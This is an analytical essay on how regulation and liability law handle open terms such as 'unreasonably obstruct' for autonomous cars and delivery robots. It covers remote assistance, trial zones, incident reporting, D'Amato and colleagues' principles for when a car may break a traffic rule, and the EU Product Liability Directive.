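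Conditions can also change during a journey. If fog comes down while a car is on a motorway, the car leaves its domain even though it is still inside its permitted area. It then needs somewhere to stop or help from a person.

### Stopping or asking a person

Stopping gives people time to decide, and for a slow robot on a wide pavement it is often the best response to doubt. It is much less suitable when the doubt is about whether the robot is in the way, because a delivery robot that stops at a dropped kerb to work this out can obstruct people by stopping there. For a car, stopping can be dangerous, but moving to a safer place can be worse, as it was in the Cruise robotaxi case.

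A remote assistant can supply common sense that the software lacks, but needs time to do so. Ten seconds is a short time for someone to open a video feed and understand a street, yet a car at 30 mph covers about 134 metres in that time. The car therefore usually has to slow down or stop before it can use the answer. This makes remote help suitable for a blocked lane or a confusing sign, but not for a child running into the road.

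Under the British Act, a vehicle travels "autonomously" only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving". An assistant who answers questions from a stationary car seems compatible with that, but one who watches live video, ready to press a stop button, probably isn't. The Act's wording does not obviously settle the intermediate case of an assistant who watches ten cars at once and can pause any of them.

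Regulations under the Act can require journeys without a responsible person on board to have a licensed operator with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. Where a person on board may have to take over, the car must give enough warning, keep driving safely in the meantime, and "deal safely" with the situation if the person does nothing. The fallback therefore still requires the car to act safely, even when its system cannot tell what is safe.

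People also make mistakes, as Waymo's remote assistant did about the school bus in Austin. But a company can train assistants, have a second one check difficult answers, and identify who made a decision. Asking people therefore still has an advantage over leaving the decision to the software, because their mistakes are easier to trace and correct than faulty behavior the software has learned from examples.

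The wording of the question matters more when the problem is open texture. A yes-or-no question about a fact is useful only when the software has already chosen the right category. In a situation that nobody foresaw, the assistant needs to see the scene and be asked something closer to "what should happen here?" That question takes longer to answer, and the staff who answer it need the authority to decide what happens as well as a view of the scene.

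### Trial zones and incident reports

Regulators can let robots operate in a limited area and watch what trouble an open term causes, instead of trying to predict it. Japan began doing this in 2003 with a special zone for robots in Fukuoka Prefecture, where the authorities made it easier to get permission to experiment on public roads. Researchers tested two-legged robots there, and other zones followed. In April 2023 a change to Japan's traffic law allowed remotely operated delivery robots onto pavements across the country at up to 6 km/h.

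Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues propose a more systematic version for Europe. Researchers would identify the most important risks, then test robots in simulators, testing zones, "living labs" where people use them in everyday settings, and finally the market. The researchers would turn the results into information that policymakers and standards committees could use. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues argue that robot regulation currently lacks the kind of evidence that food and medicine regulators expect.

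Trials are small, and the British consultation paper concedes that they will not soon produce enough data to test a numerical safety target. This is a strong objection to using trials to measure a crash rate, but a weaker one to using them to find situations that a rule's wording does not settle. One wheelchair user stuck behind one robot is enough to show that nobody has decided how long the robot may wait. A trial with fifty robots could well reveal that gap in its first week, although it might easily miss a problem that appears only when thousands of robots do the same thing at once.

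Incident reporting continues the process after the trial. Weng and colleagues separated regulation before people and robots interact from regulation afterwards. Reports connect the two, because what happens on one street can change the rules for the next model. The UN regulation requires manufacturers to report "critical and significant occurrences", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The British Act allows regulations that require companies to collect information and share it with public authorities, and the Secretary of State will have to publish a yearly assessment of the vehicles' performance.

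"Significant" is also an open term, and a company will probably read it as meaning crashes and near misses. A robot that delays someone for twenty seconds may never appear in a report. Regulators could catch such cases by also asking companies to report every incident in which their staff disagreed about what the robot should have done. Companies would find that uncomfortable, and some would record fewer disagreements. Regulators would still learn more about unsettled terms from an incomplete list than from crash reports.

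### When a car may break a traffic rule

The arrangements described so far leave time for somebody to think. D'Amato and colleagues consider what a car should do when it must act immediately, for example when it can avoid hitting a pedestrian only by crossing a double yellow line. They argue that American law already contains the answer, so developers need neither new legislation nor a solution to the trolley problem.

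Their starting point is the defence of necessity. A driver who uses it admits breaking the law but argues that there was no reasonable alternative. Florida's instructions to juries require a real and imminent threat of significant harm that the driver did not intentionally cause. The harm avoided must also outweigh the harm done. From this and the general duty of care, D'Amato and colleagues derive four principles:

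- Principle 0: the car keeps a strict duty of care to every road user and may not breach its duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another.
- Principle 1: the car may set aside a traffic rule to avoid or lessen an imminent collision if no lawful option would avoid it, if obeying would lead to greater harm, and if the car breaches no duty to anyone else.
- Principle 2A: otherwise, the car obeys every explicit rule.
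- Principle 2B: where a rule needs interpretation, the car chooses manoeuvres that improve its own mobility or other people's, as long as they present no unreasonable risk.

To apply the principles, the planner surrounds the car with a "duty of care envelope", the minimum acceptable distance to other people and vehicles. If a pedestrian steps out and braking will not prevent a collision, the car may cross the double line and return, provided the other lane is empty. If crossing would bring an oncoming vehicle inside the envelope, the car must stay in its lane and brake as hard as it can, even though it will hit the pedestrian.

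The size of the envelope can therefore determine whether somebody gets hurt. Suppose an autonomous car needs two seconds to go round a pedestrian, an oncoming car is 80 metres away, and both cars are travelling at 14 m/s. The gap between the cars shrinks by 56 metres, leaving 24. The autonomous car may swerve and miss the pedestrian if its envelope is 20 metres, but must stay in its lane if the envelope is 30 metres. D'Amato and colleagues warn that an overcautious envelope removes ways of avoiding a collision, but the law they rely on contains no figure, so the developer has to supply one.

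Principle 2B deals directly with open terms. It allows a car to treat a double-parked vehicle as an "obstruction" and drive round it when that is reasonably safe. If the local rule made an exception for obstructions, the car stuck behind the furniture lorry could then pass. The principle would be less helpful for the robot at the dropped kerb, because waiting there helps the robot make progress, moving away helps the wheelchair user, and the principle does not rank one person's mobility above another's.

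Principle 1 is also narrower than the defence it is based on. D'Amato and colleagues cite a Californian case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, in which the judge wrote that nobody can reasonably be expected to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". Their principle covers only imminent collisions, so it doesn't help a robotaxi carrying a bleeding passenger or a car trapped behind an abandoned lorry as a wildfire approaches. One of their examples allows speeding "otherwise as permitted by law", but they give the car no test for when that applies. They advise developers to raise rules that seem pointless with regulators, which is good advice but would take too long to help the passenger.

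The principle should arguably stay narrow. A planner typically looks about ten seconds ahead, so it can predict a collision much better than it can judge a medical emergency. A general permission to break the law for a greater good would also let a company decide, through its software, whose good counts. The public seems divided about going further. Ricci and colleagues report very mixed responses when Britain's law commissions asked whether automated vehicles should ever mount the pavement, exceed the speed limit or edge through pedestrians. In emergencies that don't involve a collision, it may be better to let a remote operator authorise the breach and answer for it afterwards.

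### Paying for the harm that remains

Some robots will still hurt people in situations where nobody had settled how the rules apply. In the EU, the revised Product Liability Directive (2024) will often determine who pays. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it does not provide "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or the safety that the law requires. A court must consider, among other things, how people could reasonably be expected to use the product and whether it can keep learning after it is sold.

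This test is as open as "unreasonably obstruct", but a court applies it when the facts are known and both sides can argue their case. Suppose a delivery robot blocks a dropped kerb for twenty seconds, a wheelchair user cannot get off the road, and a van hits her. The court would ask whether people are entitled to expect a robot to clear the kerb for someone who needs it. The manufacturer could explain why it chose twenty seconds, but its choice would not bind the court. If the robot was defective, every other robot with the same software probably was too. One judgment could then lead the company to correct the whole fleet, whereas a judgment against a careless driver does very little to change how other drivers behave.

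A manufacturer might argue that it could not have foreseen the situation. The directive allows a defence where the state of scientific and technical knowledge made a defect impossible to discover, though member states may restrict it. The test is what anyone could have discovered, which is much harder to meet than a test of what the company's engineers considered. Foreseeing a wheelchair user at a dropped kerb required no new scientific knowledge. A manufacturer also cannot avoid liability by showing that the defect appeared after the sale if it came from a software update under the manufacturer's control. That would matter in a case like Waymo's, where an update changed how the cars applied "impeding".

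Claimants may struggle to show what went wrong inside a complicated machine. The directive therefore lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. In some difficult cases, courts can also presume that a product was defective. The directive does not apply in Britain, where a 2018 Act makes the insurer pay for accidents caused by an insured vehicle driving itself. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) predicts that more of that responsibility will fall on manufacturers, software developers and fleet operators. Insurers want access to vehicle data to establish whether a person or the system was driving.

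Liability compensates people only after they have suffered harm that the law recognises. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data. A wheelchair user who waits in the road for twenty seconds and gets home safely can claim nothing under it, however many others have the same experience. As economists would argue, the prospect of paying damages probably makes companies more careful to prevent injuries. But it may also give them a financial reason to keep robots stationary, because a robot that waits too long seldom injures anybody. Protecting people from these delays therefore falls to a regulator who can fine the company or suspend its permit.
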